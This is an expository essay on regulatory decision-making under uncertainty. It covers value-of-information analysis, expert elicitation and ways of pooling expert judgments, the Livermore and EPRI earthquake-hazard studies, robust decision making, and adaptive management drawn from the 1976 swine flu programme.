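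The test is more useful for ruling studies out than for justifying them. Perfect information about a serious hazard could often change a decision, but real studies are imperfect, slow and expensive. Before paying for one, an agency needs at least a rough idea of what the result would be worth.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much a decision can be expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something before making it. The Institute of Medicine committee explained it with a business example. A manager can choose a safe option that earns $500,000 or a risky one that earns $1 million if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. The event has a 40% chance, so the risky option earns $400,000 on average and the manager should choose the safe one.

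If the manager could find out in advance whether the event will happen, they would take the risky option if it will and the safe option otherwise. The expected profit would be 0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $500,000 = $700,000. This is $200,000 more than the safe option earns, so perfect information is worth $200,000.

The manager can get the same answer from regret, the gap between the outcome of the option chosen and that of the option that would have been best. With the safe option, the regret is zero if the event doesn't happen and $500,000 if it does. The expected regret is therefore 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000. The two figures match because both measure what the manager expects to lose by choosing without knowing. This works only for the option that is best on current information, since the risky option has an expected regret of $300,000. (People can also use regret to choose without any probabilities,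 as some methods for deep uncertainty do.)

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose the manager can buy one that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. By Bayes' rule, a forecast that it will happen raises the probability from 40% to about 73%, which makes the risky option better. A forecast that it won't happen lowers the probability to about 14%, which makes the safe option better. A manager who follows the forecast earns $600,000 on average, so the forecast is worth $100,000, half as much as perfect information. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a forecast that the event will happen raises the probability only to 50%, where both options pay the same on average.

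The Institute of Medicine committee defined three measures of this kind. In the formulas below, u(a, s) is the result of option a when the truth is s, E is an average weighted by the current probabilities, and max picks the best option. x is the study's result, and a₀ is the option that looks best when the analyst sets every unknown to a single central estimate.

| Measure | Formula | Business example |
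|---|---|---|
| Expected value of perfect information | E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)] | $700,000 − $500,000 = $200,000 |
| Expected value of sample information | E[max E(u(a, s) given x)] − max E[u(a, s)] | $600,000 − $500,000 = $100,000 |
| Expected value of including uncertainty | max E[u(a, s)] − E[u(a₀, s)] | $500,000 − $500,000 = $0 |

The last measure is zero here because a manager who treated the risky option as certain to pay $400,000 would still choose the safe one. It was large in the earlier example of a pollutant that either kills 100 people a year or is harmless. An official who treated the average of 25 deaths a year as certain would require the filter, which has an expected loss of $287.5 million a year, instead of the ban, which has a loss of $200 million. Including the uncertainty is therefore worth $87.5 million a year. Perfect information would be worth another $150 million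 a year, because the official would ban the pollutant only if it was harmful, which would cut the expected loss to $50 million.

The committee suggested comparing the value of including uncertainty with the value of perfect information. If the first is far greater, an agency should describe the uncertainty properly and go ahead with the decision. If including uncertainty is worth little, analysts may be able to use single estimates. More research could still be useful in that case. In the business example, perfect information was worth $200,000 even though including the uncertainty was worth nothing.

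### Choosing what to study

The same arithmetic can help an agency choose between studies. The 2009 National Academies committee gave an example in which an action's benefit is most likely 20, with a 10% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 40. Its cost is most likely 15, with a 10% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 45. The committee calculated an 18% chance that the cost exceeds the benefit.

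It did not calculate the value of learning more before deciding, but the same numbers are enough to do so. If the units are millions of dollars, the action gains $4 million on average, so an agency that has to choose now should go ahead. Learning the exact benefit first would be worth $0.7 million, because the agency could drop the action if the benefit were only $10 million. Learning the exact cost first would be worth $2.4 million, because the agency could drop the action if the cost were $45 million. An agency that spent its whole research budget on toxicology would learn more about the benefit, when learning about the cost is worth more.

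*Tiered Chemical Testing* (Yokota, Gray and colleagues, 2004), a study of real test programmes, reached a similar conclusion. In December 2000 EPA asked manufacturers to sponsor toxicity tests for 23 chemicals to which children were likely to be exposed. Testing was to proceed in tiers, so someone had to decide when there was enough information about a chemical. The paper modelled how EPA might use the results and found that information about exposure and the cost of controls was important in deciding whether to do more toxicity tests. This makes sense, because a test is worth little if exposure is so low that even a potent chemical would do hardly any harm, or if controls are so cheap that EPA should impose them anyway.

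Yokota and colleagues assumed that a regulator without suitable human data on a chemical cannot act until that chemical has been tested in animals. The regulator may therefore have to order a test just to be allowed to regulate, even when the result is fairly predictable.

The best testing strategy also depended on what the regulator was trying to achieve. The researchers compared three goals:

- getting the largest possible net benefit for society
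- controlling exposure as far as possible while the benefits still exceed the costs
- controlling exposure as far as technology allows while the lifetime cancer risk is above a set level

The net benefits differed greatly at exposure levels where these goals led to different actions. An analyst therefore cannot say what a test is worth until someone has chosen the goal, which for EPA often means looking at the statute.

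Few agencies seem to have used value-of-information calculations for actual decisions. Yokota and Thompson (2004), in *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions*, reviewed the published applications and found that they were mainly demonstrations, because the problems were so complex to model and solve. EPA (2023) still described practical applications in toxicology as lacking.

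### The cost of waiting

EPA's own method for valuing a test (EPA, 2023) starts with what the test would be worth if its result arrived immediately, then subtracts the costs of delay and testing. EPA presented its treatment of time as new, although Yokota and colleagues had already counted the cost of postponing controls.

Delay can easily cancel out the value of a good study. Suppose EPA's decision on the pollutant in the earlier example will matter for 20 years, and research could establish for certain whether the pollutant kills anyone. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the research, the expected losses are as follows.

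| What EPA does | Answer after 5 years | Answer after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bans the pollutant now and does no research | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Does nothing until the answer arrives | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Bans the pollutant until the answer arrives | $1.75 billion | $3.25 billion |

If the research takes 15 years, waiting for it before acting is no better than banning the pollutant and never doing the research. Banning the pollutant first and studying it afterwards is best in both columns, but the calculation assumes that EPA can lift the ban at no cost. A company that has closed its factory may not reopen it. The Institute of Medicine committee advised that waiting makes more sense when delay does little harm, research is cheap, and a decision would be expensive to change later.

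The 2009 committee compared slow risk assessment to slow medical diagnosis, because in both cases the delay itself adds to the risk. An agency that spends too long on one hazard also neglects others.

### When people disagree about the inputs

Paoli (2023), in *Parameterization of VOI Models Used in the Case Study*, lists the inputs that EPA's method needs. The first is the uncertainty about the chemical's toxicity before testing, which analysts have to express as a probability distribution. Others include how much a test would reduce that uncertainty, how long it would take, what it would cost and how many people are affected. The Institute of Medicine committee warned that many such inputs are subjective and hard to defend, and that EPA may have to explain to the public why it postponed a decision because of them.

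In the business example, the value of the forecast depends on the initial probability. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance should pay up to $100,000 for the forecast that is right 80% of the time. The same forecast is worth nothing to someone who starts at 5% or to someone who starts at 90%, because neither would change their decision, even though they would choose opposite options. A favourable forecast would raise the first person's probability to only about 17%, and they would still choose the safe option. An unfavourable forecast would lower the second person's probability to only about 69%, and they would still choose the risky option.

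A chemical company and an environmental group could each expect a toxicity study to change only the other's mind. An analyst who calculates the study's value from one set of probabilities would miss this. It would probably help to ask each party in advance which result would change its preferred option. If neither can name one, the study is unlikely to end the dispute, though it may still help an official who is less sure.

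In its work on the design of assessments, the 2009 National Academies committee saw further obstacles to the method. Analysts have to predict how an official would respond to each result, which is often guesswork, and few officials have experience with the method. The committee therefore recommended formal calculations only for highly quantified problems with clear decision rules, particularly where the stakes are high and delay is risky.

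For most decisions, the National Academies preferred a structured argument for how a study could change the choice and why that would improve the outcome. Such an argument can favour modest research. If the effect of a ban depends on how many firms still use an outdated technology, a small survey of those firms may help the decision more than a large and scientifically important study.

### Dioxin and the charge of delay

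Critics of uncertainty analysis say that demands for more of it delay rules. The 2009 committee said such delay is easy to cause because science has no natural end point, and scientists learn to wait for peer review and replication before drawing a conclusion. There is always a scientific case for one more study, and an agency that stops to meet a deadline can be accused of making an unscientific decision. Someone who wants to prevent a rule only has to show that the question is still open, not that a chemical is safe.

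EPA's 1994 draft reassessment of dioxin left open how dangerous low doses are. In 2009 the National Academies committee wrote that problems of uncertainty and variability could delay an assessment "for decades in the case of dioxin". It meant the problems of extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to people, and of working out how much people differ in susceptibility. Researchers can refine their answers to these questions indefinitely, and they had no point at which to stop because they were assessing dioxin in general rather than comparing several emission limits.

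The dioxin case shows that an assessment can take decades, but not that anyone asked for more analysis just to cause delay. The risk from low doses was genuinely uncertain and a great deal was at stake, so a value-of-information analysis might well have supported some further research. Judging whether the delay was worth it would require knowing what EPA would have done with an earlier, rougher answer, and how much exposure that would have prevented.

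The Institute of Medicine committee's general advice was that uncertainty analysis should not significantly delay decisions. It also asked EPA to say which uncertainties it could reduce in the near term and which it could not. The committee hoped this openness would lead people to see unresolved uncertainty as normal and make it harder to use as an excuse for waiting.

But the committee also wanted EPA to analyse uncertainty about costs and technology, which gives opponents of a rule more to dispute. Recommendation 7 should limit this problem, because it lets EPA decline an analysis that could not change the decision. EPA could defend declining more easily if it had stated at the planning stage which results would change its decision.

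## Using experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

To estimate what a study is worth, or how many deaths a rule would prevent, an agency often needs a probability that no dataset contains. It can ask experts through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining their probabilities for unknown quantities. According to the 2009 National Academies report, risk analysts have used it since 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on expert judgment to estimate how likely a reactor was to fail. EPA has used it less. The experts' answers may differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the agency then has to decide whether and how to combine them.

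### The seven steps

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes a seven-step procedure for estimating how often earthquakes will shake a nuclear plant. Most of the procedure would also work for other hazards.

1. The organisers choose the questions, such as how large an earthquake a particular fault could produce. Elicitation is expensive, so they keep to questions whose answers could noticeably change the result.
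2. They choose the experts. Technical societies, government bodies and other specialists nominate candidates, and the organisers look for people who will weigh every credible theory instead of promoting their own. They also agree in advance on grounds for removing someone from the panel.
3. The experts meet to make sure they understand the questions in the same way. They all receive the same data, and they may split a hard question into easier ones.
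4. A specialist in elicitation trains them to express what they know as probabilities and warns them about common biases.
5. The organisers interview each expert face to face and check the answers for consistency. An expert who has given a rate of earthquakes might learn that it implies a very large one every 50 years, and reconsider.
6. The organisers show the panel everyone's answers, let people revise their own, and combine the results.
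7. They write up the reasoning as well as the numbers.

Each expert normally gives a range or a probability distribution for a quantity. For example, an expert might think a fault's largest possible earthquake is equally likely to be above or below magnitude 6.5, with a 5% chance of being above 7.2.

The meeting in step 3 can remove a lot of disagreement before anyone gives a number. In benchmark exercises on risk assessment at Ispra, Italy, much of the apparent disagreement arose because people had misinterpreted the problem.

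### Anchoring, overconfidence and other objections

The 1996 National Research Council committee was cautious about elicitation because of psychological research on judgment. In one experiment, researchers asked two groups how many Americans die each year from various causes, after telling one group that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year and the other that motor-vehicle accidents kill 50,000. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for all the other causes, an effect called anchoring. An analyst who opens each interview by mentioning the agency's current estimate may pull every expert towards it, and their agreement will then look like independent support.

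Experts also tend to be overconfident, especially about hard questions. The 1996 committee noted that people judge best when the task is easy, the standard of accuracy is clear, and they often find out how well they did. Someone estimating highway deaths has these advantages over someone estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

Organisers can test experts for overconfidence with questions whose answers they know. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time and only half of them do, the ranges are too narrow. Some analysts give more weight to experts who do well on such tests, though the 2009 National Academies committee reported that specialists still disagreed about the merits of doing so. The committee also saw a problem with training and testing experts on something nobody can observe, such as the risk of a disease at the low doses people encounter in daily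 life. Results on test questions may be a poor guide to an expert's judgment of such risks.

The committee saw value in expert elicitation because data often capture only a fraction of the total uncertainty. Its concerns were the time and money involved, conflicts of interest, the difficulty of combining incompatible models, and the need for a substantial body of evidence for the experts to draw on. It concluded that elicitation would rarely help an official distinguish between the options. It said EPA should keep the method available but use it only when a decision requires it and there is enough evidence to support it.

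The 1996 committee also quoted a 1984 warning from Granger Morgan and his colleagues that an agency in a hurry may let expert opinion take the place of science, because asking experts is usually faster and cheaper than paying for research.

These are good reasons not to trust an elicited number too much, but an agency still has to use judgment. If EPA doesn't ask outside experts, its own staff have to choose a number or apply a default, usually with less discussion and documentation.

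### Freudenburg's calculation

Even with unbiased experts, an agency would need a rule for pooling their answers. The 1996 National Research Council report has a calculation by William Freudenburg in a footnote that shows how much a small chance of a high risk can matter. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 in 80% of cases, 1 in 1,000,000,000 in 10% of cases, and 1 in 1,000 in the remaining 10%. The overall probability is the weighted average:

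0.1 × 0.000000001 + 0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001008

The weighted average is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the most likely value. The 1 in 1,000 figure has a tenth of the weight but accounts for more than 99% of that average.

The same numbers could come from a panel of ten experts, with eight saying 1 in 1,000,000, one saying 1 in 1,000,000,000 and one saying 1 in 1,000. Their arithmetic mean is again about 1 in 10,000, but their median, the middle answer, is 1 in 1,000,000. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is also 1 in 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁶, because 0.1 × (−9) + 0.8 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−3) = −6. The choice of pooling rule alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of 100.

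The choice of average can easily decide what an agency does. Suppose the figures are yearly probabilities of an accident that would cost $10 billion, and a safeguard that prevents it costs $100,000 a year. The expected loss without the safeguard is about $1 million a year using the arithmetic mean, so the safeguard is well worth buying. Using the median or the geometric mean, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and the safeguard seems not to be worth its cost.

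The rules also respond differently when one expert changes an answer.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises to 1 in 100 | Lowest answer falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 800,000 | Zero |

### When each rule is defensible

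The arithmetic mean is correct for Freudenburg's example, which was about how often each probability applies. Among a million sites that fit his description, the 100,000 with a risk of 1 in 1,000 should have about 100 accidents between them, and the other 900,000 should have fewer than one. An official who relied on the median would expect one accident in total, an underestimate by a factor of about 100.

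The arithmetic mean also suits a panel of experts if the agency wants to know the expected harm and thinks each answer's weight is a fair estimate of the probability that the answer is right. But the weights usually come from the number of experts who gave each answer. Inviting ten more people who trained in the same laboratory would change the count without making their view any more likely to be true. A single high answer can also dominate the arithmetic mean, so the organisers need to find out why the expert gave it.

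The geometric mean is a good choice when experts are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and two experts say 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, the geometric mean of their estimates equals the true risk, while the arithmetic mean is about five times too high. The geometric mean is much harder to defend when the experts hold rival theories of how the harm comes about, because the result may be a number that neither theory supports. It is also zero whenever one expert calls the event impossible, whatever the others estimate.

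The median is a fair summary of what a typical panel member thinks, and one person misreading the question has little effect on it. But it doesn't reflect how far away the extreme answers are. If the highest answer has a real chance of being right, an official who multiplies the median by the damage will underestimate the expected loss.

### Deaths from fine particles

EPA had to decide whether to pool experts' judgments at all when it elicited them about fine particles, the smallest category of soot and dust that it regulates. Preventing early deaths accounted for 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in its Clean Air Act analyses from the late 1990s (EPA, 2020), so doubling the estimated effect of particles on mortality would almost double a rule's estimated benefits.

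EPA had been taking its uncertainty ranges from the confidence intervals in published studies. In 2002 an Academies panel questioned this because such intervals reflect only statistical error, and it suggested, among other things, asking experts. In the appendices to the elicitation, EPA explained that experts can consider different kinds of studies together, whereas an interval from a single study is based on that study alone.

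Industrial Economics, a consulting firm, collected experts' judgments for EPA on how mortality changes with exposure to fine particles, and finished its report in August 2006. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact of Changes*, a journal article on the findings, describes the work as a multiyear study. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil 2006) summarizes comments from six outside reviewers, including Granger Morgan, who had warned about agencies substituting elicitation for research.

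EPA then used the results in its 2006 analysis of the national air quality standard for fine particles. It calculated a separate estimate from each expert's judgment and did not weight or combine the estimates. The 2009 National Academies committee wasn't sure how an official could use a list of estimates without knowing how likely each one was. But it accepted that the range of the experts' views, and what they have in common, could be informative, and that a combined figure can hide how far the experts disagree.

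David Keith argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) for keeping experts' judgments separate, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. He thought an analyst should work out what each expert's judgment implies for the decision, and see whether the disagreement affects it.

Suppose five experts' judgments imply that a rule would bring yearly benefits of $8 billion, $12 billion, $20 billion, $30 billion and $60 billion. If the rule costs $5 billion a year, all five sets of judgments imply that it is worthwhile, so officials don't need to pool them. If it costs $25 billion, only two of the five do. The arithmetic mean of the benefits, $26 billion, is just above that cost, while the median, $20 billion, is below it. An official who saw only the mean would not know that the case for the rule depended on one expert's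 judgments.

Keith's approach works very well in the $5 billion case. In the $25 billion case the committee's complaint is fair, because the official still has to choose and can't tell how from the list of estimates. A pooled figure can then be useful, provided the analyst also reports the separate estimates and the results of the other pooling rules.

### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

After reconsidering the earthquake that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a similar one might occur there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. This prompted two large studies of the earthquake danger to nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. Both published their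 results in 1989.

| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | EPRI |
| Coverage | 69 plant sites | Most of the same sites |
| Where earthquakes start, and how often | Judgments from individual experts | Judgments from several teams of experts |
| How strongly the ground shakes | Judgments from individual experts | A weighted set of models developed by the analysts |

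Livermore and EPRI ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order. But Livermore's estimates of how often strong shaking would occur were consistently higher, and for the mean hazard the gap reached orders of magnitude. Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites that a National Research Council panel presented as examples in its 1997 review of the dispute. Livermore's range of uncertainty was also much wider.

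An engineer comparing the two studies would have seen a moderate disagreement between their medians but an enormous one between their means. The panel explained that an arithmetic mean of values spanning several orders of magnitude depends mostly on the largest, which is the same effect that drives Freudenburg's calculation.

Researchers found the causes in stages. In 1987 a Livermore team identified three technical differences. The two groups had counted earthquakes above different minimum sizes and used different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for local conditions at each site. These differences explained how the calculations diverged, but not why competent scientists had chosen such different inputs.

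One ground-motion expert also strongly influenced Livermore's results. *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, part of a Department of Energy standard, advised against using the hazard curves that this expert dominated and added that Livermore's mean "may not be realistic".

Further work at Livermore traced the discrepancy to how the organisers had obtained the experts' judgments. Once the researchers accounted for this, the gap between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to what the National Research Council panel called "small factors". The panel considered that satisfactory, given how uncertain every step of the analysis was.

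The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), made up of Budnitz and colleagues, was more guarded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI had jointly set it up because of the dispute. The committee agreed that procedure mattered more than geology, but wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. It did not try to establish which study was right. The later agreement doesn't show which was right either, because large earthquakes in the eastern United States are so rare that both groups could be wrong in the same direction for a long time without anyone noticing.

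### The SSHAC guidance

The committee's 1997 guidance is mainly about how to organise experts. It separates the role of proponent, who argues for a particular model, from that of evaluator, who weighs all the models. A small team runs the discussions and takes responsibility for the combined result. Panel members give their own estimates, then estimate what the whole community of specialists would say if everyone had seen the same evidence.

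SSHAC tried this in workshops. Experts gave varied answers when the organisers asked which single model of ground motion they would use, but the same experts gave remarkably similar answers when asked to divide weights among the models. Part of the disagreement had come from making each person pick one model. Opinion surveys of AI experts often involve no such discussion, and without it we can't separate this kind of disagreement from a real one.

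The committee hoped that panels could usually weight their members equally, which avoids arguments about who is the best expert. But it thought equal weights were justified only if the members were equally credible, relied on the same data and models to a similar extent, and were a fair sample of the wider community. Earlier studies had often used equal weights without checking any of these conditions.

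The last condition matters most when one expert is far from the rest. In an earlier study, one expert was certain of earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale throughout the north-western United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five gives such an expert a fifth of the total weight. The committee suggested that a hundredth might be fairer if nobody else in a community of a hundred would agree.

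Suppose four panel members put a yearly risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 5,000. If the fifth expert's weight falls from 20% to 1% of the total, the mean is about 1 in 91,000.

The dissenter may be right. SSHAC aimed to represent what informed specialists believe, and a whole field can be mistaken. That aim is still reasonable for a regulator, who usually cannot tell which dissenter has seen something that everyone else has missed. The committee also limited the treatment to experts who could not support their position with solid data or reasoning. However, the team in charge and the other panel members decide whether the support is solid, which gives them considerable power over a colleague. The committee recommended an independent review while the process is still under way, so that reviewers can object in time.

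A full panel is the most elaborate of the guidance's four levels of study, and the committee thought most technical questions didn't need one. About 15 years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that many earthquake studies had used the guidance as their framework.

### When interviews are unlikely to help

In its advice on deep uncertainty, the Institute of Medicine committee doubted that expert elicitation would help when the key parties disagree about how causes lead to harm, what prior probabilities to assign, or how bad each outcome would be.

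In the earthquake dispute, better elicitation removed most of the gap even though the experts used different models of ground motion. But the regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry all accepted the same general method of calculating earthquake hazards, and they paid for the new guidance together. The experts could give each of the competing models some weight. Elicitation can therefore handle disagreement about models if each side thinks the other's model deserves some weight. If a company's toxicologists give no weight to any theory on which low doses do harm, and an environmental group's toxicologists give no weight to any other theory, an interviewer can only record the disagreement.

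Some differences in experts' prior probabilities also disappear when the experts share their data and find that they have been answering different questions. If they still disagree after seeing the same evidence, further interviews won't resolve the disagreement, but an official can use their separate estimates to check whether it affects the decision.

Elicitation is least useful when the parties disagree about how much each outcome matters. Toxicologists can estimate how many illnesses a clean-up would prevent, but not how much a company or a town should spend to prevent them.

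People can sometimes settle such a dispute without agreeing on the risk. In the early 1980s, environmentalists and industry groups in the United States argued over polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals that had leaked into the ground from electrical transformers. According to the 1996 National Research Council report, the environmentalists wanted a clean-up to about 5 parts per million, the lowest level then detectable. Industry groups considered 50 safe. Each side had some scientific support, and neither could win the argument. Both eventually decided that they preferred an acceptable policy to further argument about health effects. They agreed on a standard of 25 parts per million and jointly persuaded EPA and Congress to adopt it.

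## Deciding under deep uncertainty

The two sides in the PCB dispute agreed on a clean-up standard without agreeing on how dangerous PCBs were. An official facing deep uncertainty likewise needs an option that people can support even though nobody can settle the probabilities in time. For such cases, the Institute of Medicine committee recommended scenario analysis, robust decision methods and a plan for revising the decision later.

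### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario describes a set of events that could reasonably happen. Analysts write several quite different scenarios and estimate how each option would turn out in each. Within a scenario, they can use ordinary risk assessment. For example, if nobody knows how fast a region will grow, they can estimate deaths from pollution under both slow and fast growth. If people dispute a value, such as how much a resource will matter to future generations, they can also put the competing values into different scenarios.

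The committee discouraged analysts from assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The official instead looks for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios, including pessimistic ones. Like a diversified portfolio, a robust option may do slightly worse than another if events go as expected, but it depends less on the expectation being right.

The committee's advice on worst cases is harder to follow. It wrote that the goal is to contain the risk even if the worst scenario comes true, but also that complete containment may be wasteful. It noted that the Department of Defense had moved from worst cases to more likely ones, which still requires some judgment of probability. It also thought officials could choose the scenario that gives the level of precaution they want. An official who did this could decide on the answer first and then find a scenario to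 support it.

### Three sea walls

An invented example shows how someone can choose without agreed probabilities. A coastal town has to build a sea wall, but experts disagree about how fast the sea will rise. A low wall costs $10 million, a high wall costs $60 million, and a low wall with foundations strong enough for it to be raised later costs $15 million. If the sea rises slowly, the town pays nothing more, whichever wall it built. If the sea rises fast, the town suffers $300 million of flood damage with the ordinary low wall, or pays another $60 million to raise the raisable one.

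| Option | Total cost if the sea rises slowly | Total cost if it rises fast | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | $10 million | $310 million | $250 million |
| High wall | $60 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| Raisable wall | $15 million | $75 million | $15 million |

An option's regret is its extra cost over the best choice. If the rise is slow, the low wall is the best choice and the raisable wall's regret is $5 million. If the rise is fast, the high wall is the best choice and the raisable wall's regret is $15 million. Under the minimax regret rule, the town chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which is the raisable wall.

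The town could also calculate expected costs. If p is the probability of a fast rise, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 10 + 300p for the low wall, 60 for the high wall and 15 + 60p for the raisable one. The raisable wall is cheaper than the low wall when p is above about 2%, and cheaper than the high wall when p is below 75%. An expert who puts p at 5% and another who puts it at 50% should therefore both recommend the raisable wall.

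The maxmin rule is more cautious and leads to a different choice. It compares only the worst outcome of each option, so the town would build the high wall, whose worst outcome costs $60 million rather than $75 million. That choice would cost the town an extra $45 million if the sea rises slowly and save it $15 million if the sea rises fast. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, describe minimax regret as less conservative than maxmin because it takes account of missed opportunities.

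Under minimax regret, though, adding an option that the town would never choose can change which one it does choose. Suppose the town could also move inland for $400 million, and a national fund would pay all but $20 million of this if the sea rises fast. Moving has a greatest regret of $390 million, so the town would not choose it under this rule. But moving is now the best option for a fast rise, which increases the raisable wall's regret in that case to $55 million. The high wall's greatest regret is still $50 million, so the town would now choose the high wall. The expected costs of the three walls have not changed, and the raisable wall is still the cheapest option for any p between about 2% and 75%, which is a better reason to build it than the regret figures are.

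### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than two possible futures. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute in California, developed a method for such decisions called robust decision making. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* describes it at length. Robert Lempert, one of the researchers, illustrates the need for the method with projections of American energy use from the early 1970s, which all turned out wrong even though forecasters had a century of data.

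In a conventional analysis, experts first agree on probabilities and then rank the options. Lempert (2013), in *Informing Climate-Related Decisions When the Science is Uncertain*, describes doing the analysis "backwards", by starting with a plan and looking for the conditions in which it would fail. The work goes in a loop:

1. The parties agree on what they want to achieve. They list the options and the uncertain factors, and analysts build a model that connects them.
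2. A computer tests each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. Analysts search the results for a simple description of the futures in which an option fails.
4. The parties compare how the options do in those futures and in the others, and discuss what they would give up by choosing one over another.
5. They redesign the options to repair the weaknesses and test them again.

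A town that started with the ordinary low wall would learn in step 3 that the wall fails if the sea rises fast. In step 5 an engineer might then suggest stronger foundations, which could add the raisable wall to the list.

In step 3, analysts need a description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose an option fails in 50 of 500 futures, and 41 of these failures are among the 55 futures with both fast sea-level rise and strong storms. This description covers 82% of the failures, and about 75% of the futures that fit it are failures. Analysts could cover more failures by adding conditions, but officials might then find the description too complicated to use.

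### The Port of Los Angeles and the Louisiana coast

The Port of Los Angeles had to decide whether to strengthen its terminals against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade. The terminals stand high above the present sea, so only a very large rise would threaten them. But strengthening a terminal during an upgrade is much cheaper than doing it between upgrades, so the port may regret waiting.

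Lempert and his colleagues built a simple model and ran 500 cases. They used probability distributions for the quantities that scientists understood well, such as the normal rate of sea-level rise. They treated five others as deeply uncertain and tried a wide range of values for each:

- how fast the sea would rise if an abrupt rise began (up to 30 millimetres a year)
- when such a rise would begin (between 2010 and 2100)
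- how much stormier the coast would become
- how long a terminal would stay in use (30 to 100 years)
- how high a yearly chance of flooding the port would accept (5% to 50%)

Strengthening at the next upgrade saved money only in the few cases that combined a fast, abrupt rise with a long terminal life and stormier weather. The researchers asked how likely these conditions were only after identifying them. The available science suggested about a 16% chance that an abrupt rise would be fast enough, so strengthening could pass a cost–benefit test only if a long life and more storms were both very likely. Lempert found little evidence for that and concluded that the port should not strengthen the terminals at the next upgrade.

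The researchers still had to judge whether one combination of conditions was likely enough to matter, but a conventional analysis would have required much more information about probabilities. They could not make that judgement from the number of cases that favoured strengthening, because that number depended on the ranges they chose. If they had assumed terminals could last up to 200 years, more of the 500 cases would probably have favoured strengthening, although the port's real prospects would have been the same.

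RAND also helped Louisiana plan for its coast, which stood to lose about 1,800 square miles of land over 50 years without further action. The state compared combinations of hundreds of possible projects, and many interested parties discussed the results in dozens of workshops over two years. The final plan contained 151 projects, including levees, new marshes and river diversions, and would cost about $50 billion. The state legislature approved it unanimously in May 2012.

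That is good evidence that people with different interests could accept the plan, but not that it will hold back the sea. Lempert called the plan robust over two scenarios, one moderate and one less optimistic, which is a much weaker test than the 500 cases for Los Angeles.

The Institute of Medicine committee warned that robust decision making takes a lot of computing, and that analysts must be able to work out what would happen in each scenario. If they don't know how a harm comes about, running a model thousands of times will not help. The method also tends to favour cautious options, since a robust option has to do reasonably well even in the worst scenario. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues report in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that few organisations use such methods, partly because the resources for learning them are scattered.

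### Planning to revise the decision

The raisable wall is an adaptive strategy, one that the town can change as it learns more. It protects the town only if someone measures the sea level, knows which reading should trigger the work, and has the money for it. The Institute of Medicine committee therefore wanted agencies, when they make a decision, to write down which uncertainties researchers are working on, what the agency will monitor, and when it will review the decision. This approach is called adaptive management.

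Acting can produce the missing information. Before the first American bans on smoking in bars and restaurants, hardly anyone had studied how a ban would affect their business. Once some places had introduced bans, researchers could measure the effect, so later legislatures faced less uncertainty.

The committee took its main warning from the swine flu programme of 1976. Doctors had found a new virus in four people at a US Army training centre for recruits, and one of the four had died. Nobody under 50 had antibodies from similar infections, and officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, which killed 500,000 people in the United States. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo proposing action. According to Government Executive's *Flu’s Fine Line* (2009), he called a pandemic a "strong possibility, probability unknown" in the memo, and the risk of a leak forced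 his superiors to act.

President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate every American against a flu pandemic that never came. Between 1 October and 16 December, 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu programme. The government stopped the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to a small number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

The bad outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong, because a pandemic like that of 1918 would have made the programme look wise. The World Health Organization did recommend waiting, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, attributes this to the limited capabilities of its member states, so its advice is weak evidence that the Americans had misjudged the risk.

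Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair in 1978, criticized how officials made the decision. The Institute of Medicine committee concluded from their work that a programme based on so little knowledge needs built-in points for review. More importantly, officials should say at the start which new facts would change their decision, and when. For example, they could have decided in March to stop short of mass vaccination if no second outbreak had appeared by September.

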